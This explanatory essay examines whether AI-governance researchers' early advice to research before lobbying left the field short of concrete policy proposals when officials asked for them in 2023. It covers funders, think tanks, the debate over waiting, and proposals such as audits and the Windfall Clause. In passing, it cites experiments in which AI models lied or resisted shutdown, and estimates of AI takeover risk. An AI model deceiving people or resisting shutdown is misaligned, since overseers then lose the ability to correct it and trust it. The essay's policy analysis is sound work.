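# Did putting research before advocacy leave AI governance unready in 2023?

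## The advice to research first, and the requests of 2023

AI governance covers the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most people who work on it deal with existing harms, such as discrimination by hiring software or police misuse of face recognition. A far smaller group took it up because they feared that more advanced systems could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. These researchers, and the funders and organisations that support them, make up the risk-focused field.

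From about 2017 to 2021, senior people in AI governance told newcomers to clarify basic questions before asking governments for particular policies. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and within months officials in Washington, London and Brussels wanted to know what they should do. Critics think the field had too little to offer them. Jason Green-Lowe (2025), in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, counted three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance and called the ratio backwards. Green-Lowe had run the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, so he was arguing for his own line of work. Defenders of the advice answer that early campaigning could have locked in bad rules. The dispute continued into the summer of 2026, when the head of the French think tank CeSIA complained in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*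 that there were 3.6 researchers per advocate.

### The people and the money

The field's intellectual home was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wide public to the idea of catastrophic AI risk. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by a long-standing member, describes the institute's method as finding a neglected question, showing that progress on it is possible, and then handing it to others. The method included outreach to policymakers as "a form of advocacy once important insights came about". Putting research before advocacy was thus a general habit at FHI, and it predated any view about AI policy.

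Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside FHI in 2018. It grew out of two earlier groups, at Oxford and Yale, and became an independent non-profit in 2021. The largest newcomer in Washington was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises government on AI and national security. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had led the research agency of the American intelligence services.

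Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was GovAI's largest funder and launched CSET in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. Later grants took CSET's funding past $100 million. Open Philanthropy shared the caution about policy. In the notice of the first CSET grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its staff listed their reservations, including that regulation of AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". They feared that CSET might draw official attention too early, and made the grant partly because they trusted CSET to be careful.

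In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Sam Clarke (2022) guessed that only about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited means. Many also accepted longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

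The field of AI ethics, civil rights and technology policy around them was much larger, and included university centres, privacy and consumer groups, trade associations and government offices. At Oxford, for example, the philosophy faculty that housed FHI also houses the Institute for Ethics in AI, which it launched in February 2021 after a donation from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. People in this larger field mostly studied systems already in use, and they had their own demands, some of which were in legal form years before ChatGPT.

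The line between the two is blurry. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that relatively few people in AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. A year later, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser added that the vast majority of those grants had supported people with no sympathy for longtermism, some of whom had perhaps never heard of it. One reader of Clarke's overview made the same point about CSET, saying that very few of its staff had longtermist motives. So the field funded a good deal of policy work by people who would not be counted as its members.

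### The advice

Clarke described the field's work as a spectrum from foundational to applied. At the foundational end is strategy research, the study of how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI before anyone chooses a particular policy. One question in strategy research is whether AI progress will come in a sudden jump. If it will, only a handful of companies or states may matter, and governance should concentrate on influencing them.

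Policy development turns a goal into a usable measure by settling who must do what, what threshold triggers the requirement, who enforces it and what the legal text says. Clarke's examples include a white paper on how governments could monitor AI development.

Advocacy means trying to get a policy adopted, whether by lobbying, briefing officials, campaigning or building coalitions. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, pressed for a commitment to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons.

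People hesitated to move along the spectrum because of sign uncertainty about intermediate goals. An intermediate goal is a nearer aim, such as a licensing law, that people pursue because they expect it to improve how advanced AI eventually turns out. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether reaching the goal would do good or harm. Muehlhauser's example was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might shift AI development to states with lower safety standards.

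A risk of harm can greatly raise a funder's cost per unit of benefit. Muehlhauser imagined a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If half of the 60% is really a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 10 units, at $100,000 each.

Carrick Flynn (2017) gave the best-known statement of the research-first advice in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, published that September. Flynn wrote in a personal capacity, but was then FHI's main recruiter and the project manager of its AI strategy programme. The post argued that the field's basic questions were still too tangled for ordinary researchers to answer, and that the few people with a talent for untangling them should do so. Flynn called this work "disentanglement research". Until it produced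 clearer answers, Flynn thought the field should propose little to governments, because a bad law is hard to reverse, and everyone else should build skills and positions from which they could act at short notice. Flynn reported a wide consensus for holding back. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

Flynn divided the work into strategy research, implementation (lobbying, communications, politics) and the running of organisations. According to the endnotes, Jade Leung, who commented on the draft, noticed a gap between research and implementation and asked "where does the policy research feed in?" The missing work was roughly policy development, which governments asked for in 2023.

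The advice had softened by January 2022. Clarke wanted policy work to go ahead, mostly on general measures, and warned against reaching the decisive years and "only then" learning how to develop policy. Yet in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, people in the field still described it as partly pre-paradigmatic, meaning they had not yet agreed on its core concepts, questions and methods.

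### What officials asked for

In political science, a policy window is a short period when officials are unusually willing to act on an issue. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* questioned the field just before one opened. Its introduction to the results, from early 2023, expresses regret about the timing, since ChatGPT and later events had opened "various policy windows" that the questions did not cover.

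| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| April 2023 | The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asks the public how to hold AI systems accountable |
| 16 May 2023 | A Senate subcommittee questions OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about regulation |
| May 2023 | The White House science office, OSTP, requests comments on national priorities for AI |
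| June 2023 | The British government announces a summit on AI safety |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the summit, with 28 countries attending |
| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach a political deal on the AI Act |

These requests were of different kinds. The White House science office wanted ideas, and asked whether government could promote oversight "through registration, incentives, certification, or licensing". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on national security, quoted that question in its reply and recommended, among other things, that government track the data centres able to produce the most capable models efficiently. The European Commission had already published a complete draft law in April 2021, so a useful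 contribution there was an amendment in legal language.

GovAI answered both American requests for comment, wrote memos for British officials and lent staff to the British technology ministry. Yet its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* that leading institutions felt pressure to act but "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". One should read this with some care, because GovAI was looking for new donors at the time, and a shortage of proposals is a good argument for funding people who write them. But it was also an awkward admission for the head of a research group that had spent years preparing for such a moment.

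### Four levels of readiness

Much of the dispute comes from people using "ready" to mean different things. A licence for training large models illustrates the range of meanings.

1. **A named idea.** Somebody proposes that governments should license the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, had licences for frontier models and for large computing clusters on the list.
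2. **A worked-out design.** The proposal now has a compute threshold, which is a rule that it applies to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. It also settles whether the developer needs permission before training or only before release, which tests the model must pass, which agency decides and what happens to a company that ignores the agency.
3. **Draft legal text.** A lawyer has turned the design into definitions, powers, penalties and deadlines that a legislature could vote on.
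4. **Text with sponsors and a supporting coalition.** Legislators have put their names to the bill, and organisations with some weight are working to pass it.

Muehlhauser's list came out in April 2023, a month after GPT-4. He wrote in the same post that, until then, it had been difficult to know which policy goals would help at all. That July, several GovAI researchers co-published a paper that GovAI ranks "among the earliest and most thorough treatments" of the case for regulating frontier models. The paper offers licensing as one option, alongside a supervisory authority with the power to punish violations, so it is more detailed than an idea but less detailed than a design. If GovAI's ranking is right, even proposals with this much detail were rare before the summer of 2023.

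Turning a design into legal text is an especially big step for a licence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a strong American regime for tracking and licensing "would almost certainly require new legislation". Existing statutes, such as the Defense Production Act, might achieve some of the same aims. An official who favoured such a regime but had no draft bill would have had to rely on those statutes.

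Some parts of a proposal can reach a higher level than others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the clauses on overriding state laws in OpenAI's 2026 plan for federal regulation were far more complete than those on thresholds, measurement and assessors. Governments also sometimes act before a proposal is finished. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted the deployment of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold one back, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes as a "de facto" licensing scheme. The levels measure how much of the work someone has done before officials act, but they don't predict whether officials will act.

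### Three claims in one question

The charge that the research-first advice left the field unready contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

The claim that few proposals were ready in 2023 is the easiest to check, because designs and bills are dated. The early signs support it. Matthijs Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI governance* (2023), found more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, an essay on the end of Green-Lowe's group, describes most governance research as still "several steps removed from concrete, implementable policies". But Maas also estimated that the review captured at best about 70% of the relevant work, because much of it never appears in public. Unpublished work, such as private memos to officials, could mean that the field was more prepared than it looked.

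It is harder to tell whether the advice caused the shortage, because sixty people might have fallen short whatever advice they followed. Muehlhauser's 2021 account lists three bottlenecks: too few suitable people, no clarity about which goals to pursue, and research questions that were hard to hand to outsiders. Bad luck at Oxford may have been another. The Future of Humanity Institute could not raise money or hire freely after its faculty imposed a freeze in 2020, and it closed in April 2024.

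Timing is another possible explanation. Muehlhauser guessed in 2021 that the decisive period for AI, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. A field planning around those dates would have had no reason to have draft bills ready in 2023.

Disagreement about goals may also have caused both the advice to research first and the shortage of proposals. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus, perhaps less than a few years before. People who cannot agree on what to ask for tend to recommend research and to have few proposals, even if neither causes the other. *A summary of current work in AI governance* reported more agreement on goals by June 2023. The research may have produced that agreement, or people may simply have been responding to the arrival of GPT-4. To attribute the shortage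 to the advice, we would want to find people who could have drafted policy and chose not to, or funders who turned such work away.

The remaining claim is that earlier advocacy would have brought a better result than waiting did. Someone can accept that the field's own advice left it unready and still think it was right to wait. No document settles this, because the claim is about what would have happened. The closest evidence is the record of groups that did campaign early, along with where the measures that governments adopted came from and what later happened to them.

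The answer also depends on what an early campaign would have asked for. In 2017 Flynn was willing to make only three or four requests of governments: fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, avoid an arms race and, more tentatively, set up joint research projects between states. The list did not include a licence or a compute threshold. Advocates in 2018 would have had to work with that list, unless dealing with officials had taught them what else to ask for.

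## The arguments for waiting, and the objections to them

Flynn kept the list of requests short because almost anything longer might have included a mistake. That worry doesn't justify waiting on its own, since people who are unsure about a law can still decide to gamble on it. The case for research first rests on four premises:

- Nobody knows yet whether most policies would do good or harm.
- Governments find it hard to undo a bad policy once they have adopted it.
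- Research will show, soon enough to matter, which policies are good.
- People who hold back now will still be able to act when the answer arrives.

The argument needs all of them. If laws were easy to repeal, for example, a government could try one and see what happened.

### Nobody knows which policies would help

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn listed some questions that had no good answer in 2017. Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser? Should there be a national AI laboratory, or more public money for AI research? How should governments regulate lethal autonomous weapons? Should developers be strictly liable for accidents, meaning they would pay for damage even if they had been careful?

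The doubt extended to things that most reformers take for granted. Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that openness, antitrust law and campaigns against autonomous weapons might be bad, and that corporate concentration and weaker cybersecurity might be good. Flynn found all of this counter-intuitive. One such argument might be that if the danger comes from companies racing each other, an antitrust case that splits one laboratory into three could make it worse.

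Even the short list of safe requests was disputed. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had read the draft, objected to Flynn's tentative idea of joint research projects between states because big new projects might leak information and make the subject more political than it needed to be. Governments could instead subsidise existing developers who agreed to inspections, though he saw drawbacks in that too. Of the three requests that remained, only the one for research funding specifies what a government should do. Brundage pointed out that there are many imaginable ways to avoid an arms race and that nobody knew which was best.

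Muehlhauser uses arithmetic to show how the same worry affects a grant's value for money. A grant with a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm has an expected value of only 20 units, half that of a grant with the same chance of success and no risk of harm.

The risky grant is still worth making if the alternative is to do nothing. Muehlhauser turned such grants down because Open Philanthropy had better uses for the money. It funds only projects that clear a high bar of benefit per dollar, and it can save whatever it does not spend. He added that he was more often unsure whether a grant would do good or harm in AI governance than in other areas, such as technical research on making AI systems do what their designers want. This reasoning explains why a foundation would hold back, but it applies less well to an experienced lobbyist with a free year,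 who cannot save that time for later.

Green-Lowe answered in 2025 that some policies are plainly good. He wanted developers to check with at least one other party, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or an employee with legal whistleblower protection, before deploying a model that cost a billion dollars. He put the cost of a strict version at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion a year for the industry. He weighed this against a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which would be worth $1 trillion if a life is worth $1 million, a figure he considered low.

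This calculation assumes the very thing in dispute. If a law raised the chance of the same catastrophe by 0.1%, perhaps because development moved somewhere less careful, it would do a trillion dollars of damage. Green-Lowe's case therefore depends on his replies to particular stories about how a law might backfire, and several of these are good:

- **Companies might move abroad.** They already pay Silicon Valley rents when they could save billions by moving a hundred miles. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called threats to leave "just theater".
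- **Small companies might go under.** A firm that can spend a billion dollars on computing can spend a million on an audit.
- **The government might seize the industry.** President Truman tried to take over the steel mills in 1952, in the middle of a war, and the Supreme Court stopped him. A whistleblower law is unlikely to lead to anything so drastic.

One reader, not satisfied about the first of these, wrote that investment can shift abroad even if headquarters stay, and that American cloud companies facing high barriers to training their own models might offer Chinese models instead.

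The replies are most convincing for mild measures such as audits, which cost little and are unlikely to drive anyone elsewhere. They are less convincing for a licence that lets an official stop a project, and they hardly help with Flynn's question about a national laboratory. Green-Lowe also conceded that deep uncertainty is reasonable at the very start of a field. He wrote that it might have been premature for Gregor Mendel to demand laws to protect biodiversity. Much of Green-Lowe's evidence that AI is dangerous, including experiments in which models lied or resisted being shut down, dates from 2021 or later, so his case against waiting is strong for 2025 but weaker for 2017.

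### Early laws are hard to undo

Flynn argued for waiting until the overall picture was clear and then pushing hard, because it is difficult to pass a law that is the opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop one.

The longest objection under the post came from a reader who claimed "an inside vantage point" on policymaking. The reader was apparently klevanoff, the name another commenter uses when agreeing about "wicked problems", meaning problems so tangled that no solution is ever final. The reader used the argument about path dependence to make the case against waiting. If early choices stick, the reader argued, they will be made by whoever acts first, and most of those people care less about rigour and human welfare than AI strategists do. Silence from the strategists would lead to "less considered policy" rather than no policy. AI was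 already drawing policy attention in September 2017. China had released a national AI strategy a few months before, CNAS had set up an AI programme in Washington, and American officials had noticed Vladimir Putin's remarks that month about AI's strategic importance.

The same reader listed some benefits of going early. People who introduce officials to a subject can frame it, and it seemed better for officials to first encounter AI as a safety problem than as a source of military advantage. Early advocates also gain lasting standing, while latecomers find the positions already filled. Advocates can also learn from reversible mistakes, which do less damage early than late.

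The prediction that AI would not stay neglected was correct. The argument about framing is harder to judge, because the framing could have gone wrong. Some people in the field believed that a government which understood how powerful AI might become would want to nationalise it, so they preferred not to raise the subject. Green-Lowe thought this concern no longer mattered by 2025, when public figures from the Pope to Joe Rogan were talking about AI, but it did matter in 2017. On learning from mistakes, the reader admitted that we may not know beforehand which mistakes are reversible, and suggested researching this.

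A policy may be easier to reverse than its political effects. President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI, but a commenter on Green-Lowe's post argued that advocates had created lasting Republican opposition to once fairly neutral ideas by working through one party's administration. Another reader thought the opposition was weaker than that, and noted that some Republicans in Congress were taking an interest in protecting AI whistleblowers. Green-Lowe, a leading champion of advocacy, tended to agree with this milder reading. He still thought the order, one of advocacy's main successes, was not worth it, because it reduced the risk only slightly and tended to undermine support for the laws that needed to follow. Another commenter defended the order for making the regulation of training a respectable topic.

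A failed bill can also make later ones harder to pass. The policy writer Anton Leicht worried that SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have this effect. If even California would not enact a fairly modest measure, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for it was weak. Green-Lowe replied that any serious bill draws opposition, so delay does not avoid it. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, enough to notice a serious bill whenever it was introduced. The argument is convincing for companies but less so for political parties, whose hostility depends partly on who proposed an idea and when.

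Legislators can also write laws that are easier to correct. The model bill from Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy, set up an office whose only job was to keep the technical thresholds up to date, and it let citizens petition the agency about new threats. Such clauses protect against a rule going out of date, but less so against one that was a bad idea from the start, because the agency would be updating a policy that should be repealed.

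### Research will show which policies are good

Flynn expected a few gifted people to untangle the broadest questions first. Their work would produce narrower questions that ordinary researchers could study. The answers would give the field a strategic direction, and policy recommendations would follow. Flynn thought this would "open up the floodgates" for people who wanted to put policy into practice.

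Ben Garfinkel, who later became GovAI's director, supplied an example for the endnotes. AI might improve steadily, as industrial machinery did, or it might jump from roughly its level at the time to systems more capable than humans at nearly everything. Garfinkel wanted a good classification of such scenarios so that researchers could say in which ones a policy would help. The field could not do that in 2017, and experts with different pictures of the future had trouble even explaining them to one another.

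The plan depended on people who were very hard to find. Flynn described untangling as a rare talent that nobody could identify in advance, and admitted trying it and failing. Flynn advised beginners to read around, find a topic and "do magic". Several readers complained that they could not tell what the work involved. *Disentanglement research*, the reference entry for the term on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists a June 2019 post that still raised the question of how to define it.

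Other readers doubted that the method suited the subject. One asked whether the bottleneck would ever clear, and suggested starting to act and learning from the results, since the chance to intervene in some areas might last only one to five years. Another, who had experience of the medical establishment, wrote that if ten clever effective altruists sat down to theorise about it, they would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes. This reader argued that AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are just as complicated, so the field needed people who had worked inside them.

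By July 2021 there was some evidence on whether the plan was working. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser reported that several people, himself included, had spent years trying to work out which goals were worth pursuing. It was not clear to him that they understood this much better than they had a few years earlier. He did name some research that had helped:

- work at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy on how soon advanced AI might arrive
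- CSET's studies of the semiconductor supply chain
- Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about a future economy of computer-simulated minds

But these had added only "small amounts" of clarity, because the answer depended on many factors and researchers had studied only a few of them in depth. He thought pandemic experts had found it easier to agree on a strategy.

This is the best evidence against the third premise, because Muehlhauser had funded such research and had good reason to hope it would succeed. He still thought a breakthrough might come within a few years. A commenter, weeatquince, objected that hardly anyone had really tried. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, and that it usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. If he was right, the obstacle was a clash of world views, and more papers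 of the same kind would probably not have removed it.

Early research can also be worth doing even if it settles nothing. In explaining why Open Philanthropy paid for scholarships, career advice and professional networks, Muehlhauser pointed to Allan Dafoe's "asset-decision model of research impact" and "field building model of research". In these models, much of the value of research lies in the people, institutions and connections it leaves behind, which can improve later decisions. For example, someone who writes a paper on arms races may one day advise a minister, even if the paper itself changes nothing.

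That is a fair defence of research that finds no answers, but it does not show that research is the best way to produce experts. People also become experts by drafting bills or working for a senator. Muehlhauser advised most people who wanted to do strategy research to work first in a key government or a leading AI company, ideally both. His employer, Open Philanthropy, had never backed research alone. The examples of useful work that it published in 2020 include a series of AI seminars for congressional staff, alongside the studies of chips and forecasting.

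The "No longer endorsed" label on Flynn's essay has no date or explanation. About three years after the essay appeared, a reader asked for an updated assessment. The label shows that Flynn changed position, but not which premises Flynn gave up.

### People can act when the time comes

Flynn thought there was useful work to do while waiting, and that the field might have only "a very narrow window of time" in which to mobilise a great many people. Flynn's suggestions for the meantime included jobs in the American federal government, party politics, lobbying and technology companies. Flynn thought an influential post was worth pursuing even if the odds of getting it were low.

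In 2021 Muehlhauser gave similar advice. He wrote of a possible "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people would make the decisions that mattered most. He thought it made sense to build credibility before then through years of good service. He also noted that the plan had a weakness, because many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time, when they would be hard to recognise.

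Flynn also saw a practical weakness in that a sudden mobilisation needs organisations that can absorb people, and the field had few. FHI alone needed to fill four vacancies for administrators and other support staff within months. If a small institute struggled to find managers in a quiet year, it was optimistic to expect the field to expand rapidly in a crisis.

Green-Lowe objects that advocacy takes practice. He wrote that nobody learns politics by writing white papers, just as a paediatrician does not learn the job by publishing articles. Advocates need experience of pitching ideas to politicians, dealing with the press and organising volunteers, and they need allies who already trust them. On this view, a field that waits until its ideas are ready will have amateurs promoting them. Flynn's plan partly answers this, since someone who spends five years as a congressional aide learns politics.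 But an aide works for a member of Congress and may not be free to campaign when advocates are needed.

The head of CeSIA also argues that persuasion takes many repetitions. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied long doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods known, and found that ten minutes of talk moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly the difference between being somewhat opposed and slightly less opposed. A single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff should therefore achieve almost nothing.

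The comparison is loose, because an official who has asked for proposals is not like a voter who has just answered the door. In 2023 officials did ask, and events had already done much to persuade them. The CeSIA essay concedes that this can happen again, saying that Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in 2026, may have raised political awareness of cyber risks more than all campaigning groups combined. But it adds that this attention did not extend beyond cybersecurity, and that officials kept asking whether the whole thing was hype. A shock can make officials want to act on a danger, but someone still has to propose what to do about it.

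### What waiting is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose a policy has a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 80 units of harm. The expected value of a successful campaign for it now is 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 80 = 19 units.

Now suppose the field waits, and research has a 50% chance of revealing whether the policy is good or bad. If research reveals this, the field pushes for the policy only when it is good, which is worth 0.55 × 100 = 55. If not, the field takes the same gamble as before, worth 19. The average is 37, so waiting is worth 37 units multiplied by the chance that the field still has influence afterwards. Waiting is better than acting now if the risk of losing that influence is below about 49%, because 19 is about 51% of 37.

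The limit moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Acting now | Waiting, if influence survives | Waiting wins if the risk of losing influence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research always settles the question | 19 | 55 | 65% |
| Research settles it half the time | 19 | 37 | 49% |
| Research settles it one time in ten | 19 | 22.6 | 16% |
| Half the time, but a bad policy does only 20 units of harm before repeal | 46 | 50.5 | 9% |
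| Half the time, but if the field loses influence others pass a rule that does 20 units of harm | 19 | 37 | 32% |

About five years passed between Flynn's essay and ChatGPT. A 49% risk of losing influence over that period is about 12% a year, and a 16% risk is about 3% a year. Muehlhauser's 2021 report suggests that research settled such questions much less than half the time. If so, waiting made sense only for people who were very confident of keeping their influence.

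But the result depends even more on how promising the policy looks initially. If we swap the odds, so that the policy has a 45% chance of doing good and a 55% chance of doing harm, acting now is worth 1 unit. Waiting, with research that works half the time, is worth 23, and is the better choice unless the field's chance of losing its influence is above about 96%. Two people who differ by ten percentage points on a policy's chance of doing good can therefore reach opposite conclusions about waiting, even if they agree about everything else, which may be why the dispute persists.

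The illustration leaves out the cost of the research and any harm that AI does in the meantime. It also assumes that a campaign always succeeds and that the field has only two choices.

### Drafting without campaigning

A third choice is to write the policy without campaigning for it. This is part of the work that Jade Leung found missing from Flynn's scheme. Flynn did want more people with legal expertise, but mainly to help answer strategic questions.

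The idea of including policy work in the field was available in 2017, in Flynn's own essay. The endnote that records Leung's remark also quotes a draft in which Dafoe compared the field to people planning a new city. Some study the price and strength of steel, some study what developers, residents and businesses want, some draw up master plans, and some craft the policies that will get the city built.

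In practice, a small team would pick a few measures that governments might one day want, such as a licence for large training runs, and draft legal text for each. It would hold the drafts in reserve and revise them as the technology changed.

Most of the reasons for waiting don't apply to unpublished drafts. An unpublished draft commits nobody to anything, so it creates no path dependence. Uncertainty about whether a measure would help or harm also matters less, because the team can prepare for opposite conclusions, with one bill that tightens a rule and another that loosens it. If research shows that a measure would do harm, the field has lost only the few salaries spent on drafting it. Drafting may also reduce the uncertainty, because people who have to write down how an agency would enforce a rule soon find out whether it could.

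Having draft bills ready also makes waiting more likely to succeed. In the illustration, waiting was worth 37 units if influence survived. Suppose that a field without drafts misses the policy window half the time because it cannot write a bill fast enough. Waiting is then worth 18.5 units, slightly less than the 19 from acting at once, so with these numbers waiting makes sense only if the field also prepares drafts.

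There are real objections to drafting too. The team has to know what to draft, and in 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals because his expectations were still changing so much. Technical details also become outdated. Some people told the Center for AI Policy that its compute thresholds might soon make no sense, and a bill written in 2018 would have been five years old before anyone asked for it. Lawyers who never talk to officials may write something that no agency could use. An outside expert and Senate aides worked together to draft the 1991 American law on securing Soviet nuclear weapons, which Muehlhauser held up as a model.

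Publishing the drafts would help with some of this. A reader, probably klevanoff, pointed out in 2017 that ideas rarely become law overnight, and that once an idea is public, both its supporters and its critics can improve it. But once a bill is published, other people can also campaign for it. The Center for AI Policy accepted that risk. Green-Lowe later described its strategy as mainly getting legislation ready, talking to people about it and preparing for a crisis. The Center urged Congress to pass the bill immediately, but he had not been especially optimistic that Congress would.

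### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Green-Lowe's main argument for moving money from research to advocacy is that the problem is now incentives rather than ignorance. An executive who releases a model early gets a large share of the profit and glory if things go well, but suffers only a small part of the harm if people die. People understand these incentives perfectly well, and changing them takes political force, which research papers do not provide.

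A commenter suggested that the incentives were not so bad. In the commenter's view, safe AI sells better than unsafe AI, so companies would adopt good safety methods if someone invented them. Green-Lowe agreed and did not object to technical research. His complaint was about governance research, where a good idea is useless until someone with power adopts it.

The head of CeSIA, writing in 2026, argued that companies and governments were not even using the ideas they had. Laws requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a pathogen, have had supporters for years. The American government's AI plan mentioned screening, but it was still not mandatory. SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how they manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 59%. Closing that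 gap takes political will and no new research. The same argument does not apply to the gap between 59% and 100%, because no company yet does what would close it.

The essay also uses estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, to illustrate how much political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of AI systems taking over at about 45% if the world carried on roughly as it was, and about 7% with a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction. These are one researcher's guesses, and the reduction assumes that a good agreement is already in place. It does not account for how often a campaign for an agreement would produce a bad one.

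That possibility is the main remaining reason for restraint. According to the CeSIA essay, the policy writer Dean Ball takes superintelligent AI fairly seriously, but thinks that a bias towards action locks in bad rules. He also considers the American government incompetent and self-serving enough that light regulation is safer. The essay replies that the disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and that if the chance of a takeover is about one in two, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a bad law. This only partly answers Ball, because a high risk makes a harmful law more damaging as well as a good law more valuable, and he doubts that the government would write a good one.

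The essay's stronger point is that waiting no longer protects much. AI policy in the United States is already partisan, and the existing rules are already flawed. The field had much more to lose in 2017, when it held back to avoid both outcomes, than it did by 2026.

At least one prominent safety researcher thought in 2021 that the important ideas were still missing. The CeSIA essay quotes Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, who recalled thinking five years earlier that controlling AI would require deep new insights. He now believes that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, but he is much less hopeful that companies will take them. His change of view also counts in favour of research, which can evidently clear some bottlenecks, even if it did little for the ones that Muehlhauser described.

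The researcher Richard Ngo has given a different warning, which applies to both periods. He says that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, because listeners may respond by racing to build AI themselves. The founding of OpenAI is the usual example. The head of CeSIA partly agrees, but replies that advocates now have many clear requests to make, and also admits to uncertainty about whether some kinds of AI regulation would do more good than harm.

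## What the field had written, funded and staffed before 2023

By November 2022 the risk-focused field had published plenty of policy ideas, but hardly any were detailed enough for an official to know exactly what to do. Most stopped short of naming an agency, a threshold or a penalty.

Some of the people who had discussed holding back in 2017 wrote these proposals themselves, so putting research first did not rule out making proposals. Flynn, Leung, Garfinkel and Dafoe all appear in Flynn's essay, and they were four of the six people who wrote the Windfall Clause, the best-known proposal of the period.

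### Audits, windfalls and private regulators

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) started from the complaint that AI companies had published ethical principles which outsiders could not check. Its 59 authors came from 30 institutions, including OpenAI, Google, CSET and the Future of Humanity Institute. Most of its ten recommendations were for AI developers. These included running "red team" exercises (in which people attack a system to find its flaws), paying outsiders who discover problems, and telling each other about accidents. The only recommendation plainly for governments was to buy more computing power for academics.

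Brundage and colleagues' treatment of audits shows how far the thinking had got by April 2020. They described four possible arrangements, ranging from a company that audits itself and publishes some of the results to an independent body backed by government power, but did not choose between them. Nobody had established techniques for auditing AI systems, they were unsure whether licensing the auditors was feasible, and they left open who would pay. They recommended that a coalition "create a task force to research options". Three years later, in April 2023, the American telecommunications agency NTIA was asking the public how to hold AI systems accountable.

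O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, were more exact. They wanted AI companies to commit in advance to giving away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The share would rise with the company's profits as a fraction of the world economy:

| Slice of profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice given away |
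|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or about $488 billion that year. The paper also argues that American company law would allow this. Courts judge such a commitment by its expected cost when the managers make it, and that cost is small because the windfall is so unlikely.

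But the proposal, which was meant to start a debate, did not settle who would hand out the money, and it called the design of monitoring and enforcement "a significant task" still to do. It also cited an advantage in dealing with companies, since this required persuading individual firms, "not political majorities". In 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that nobody had yet drafted a sample clause for a company's charter, or tried to persuade any particular company to adopt one.

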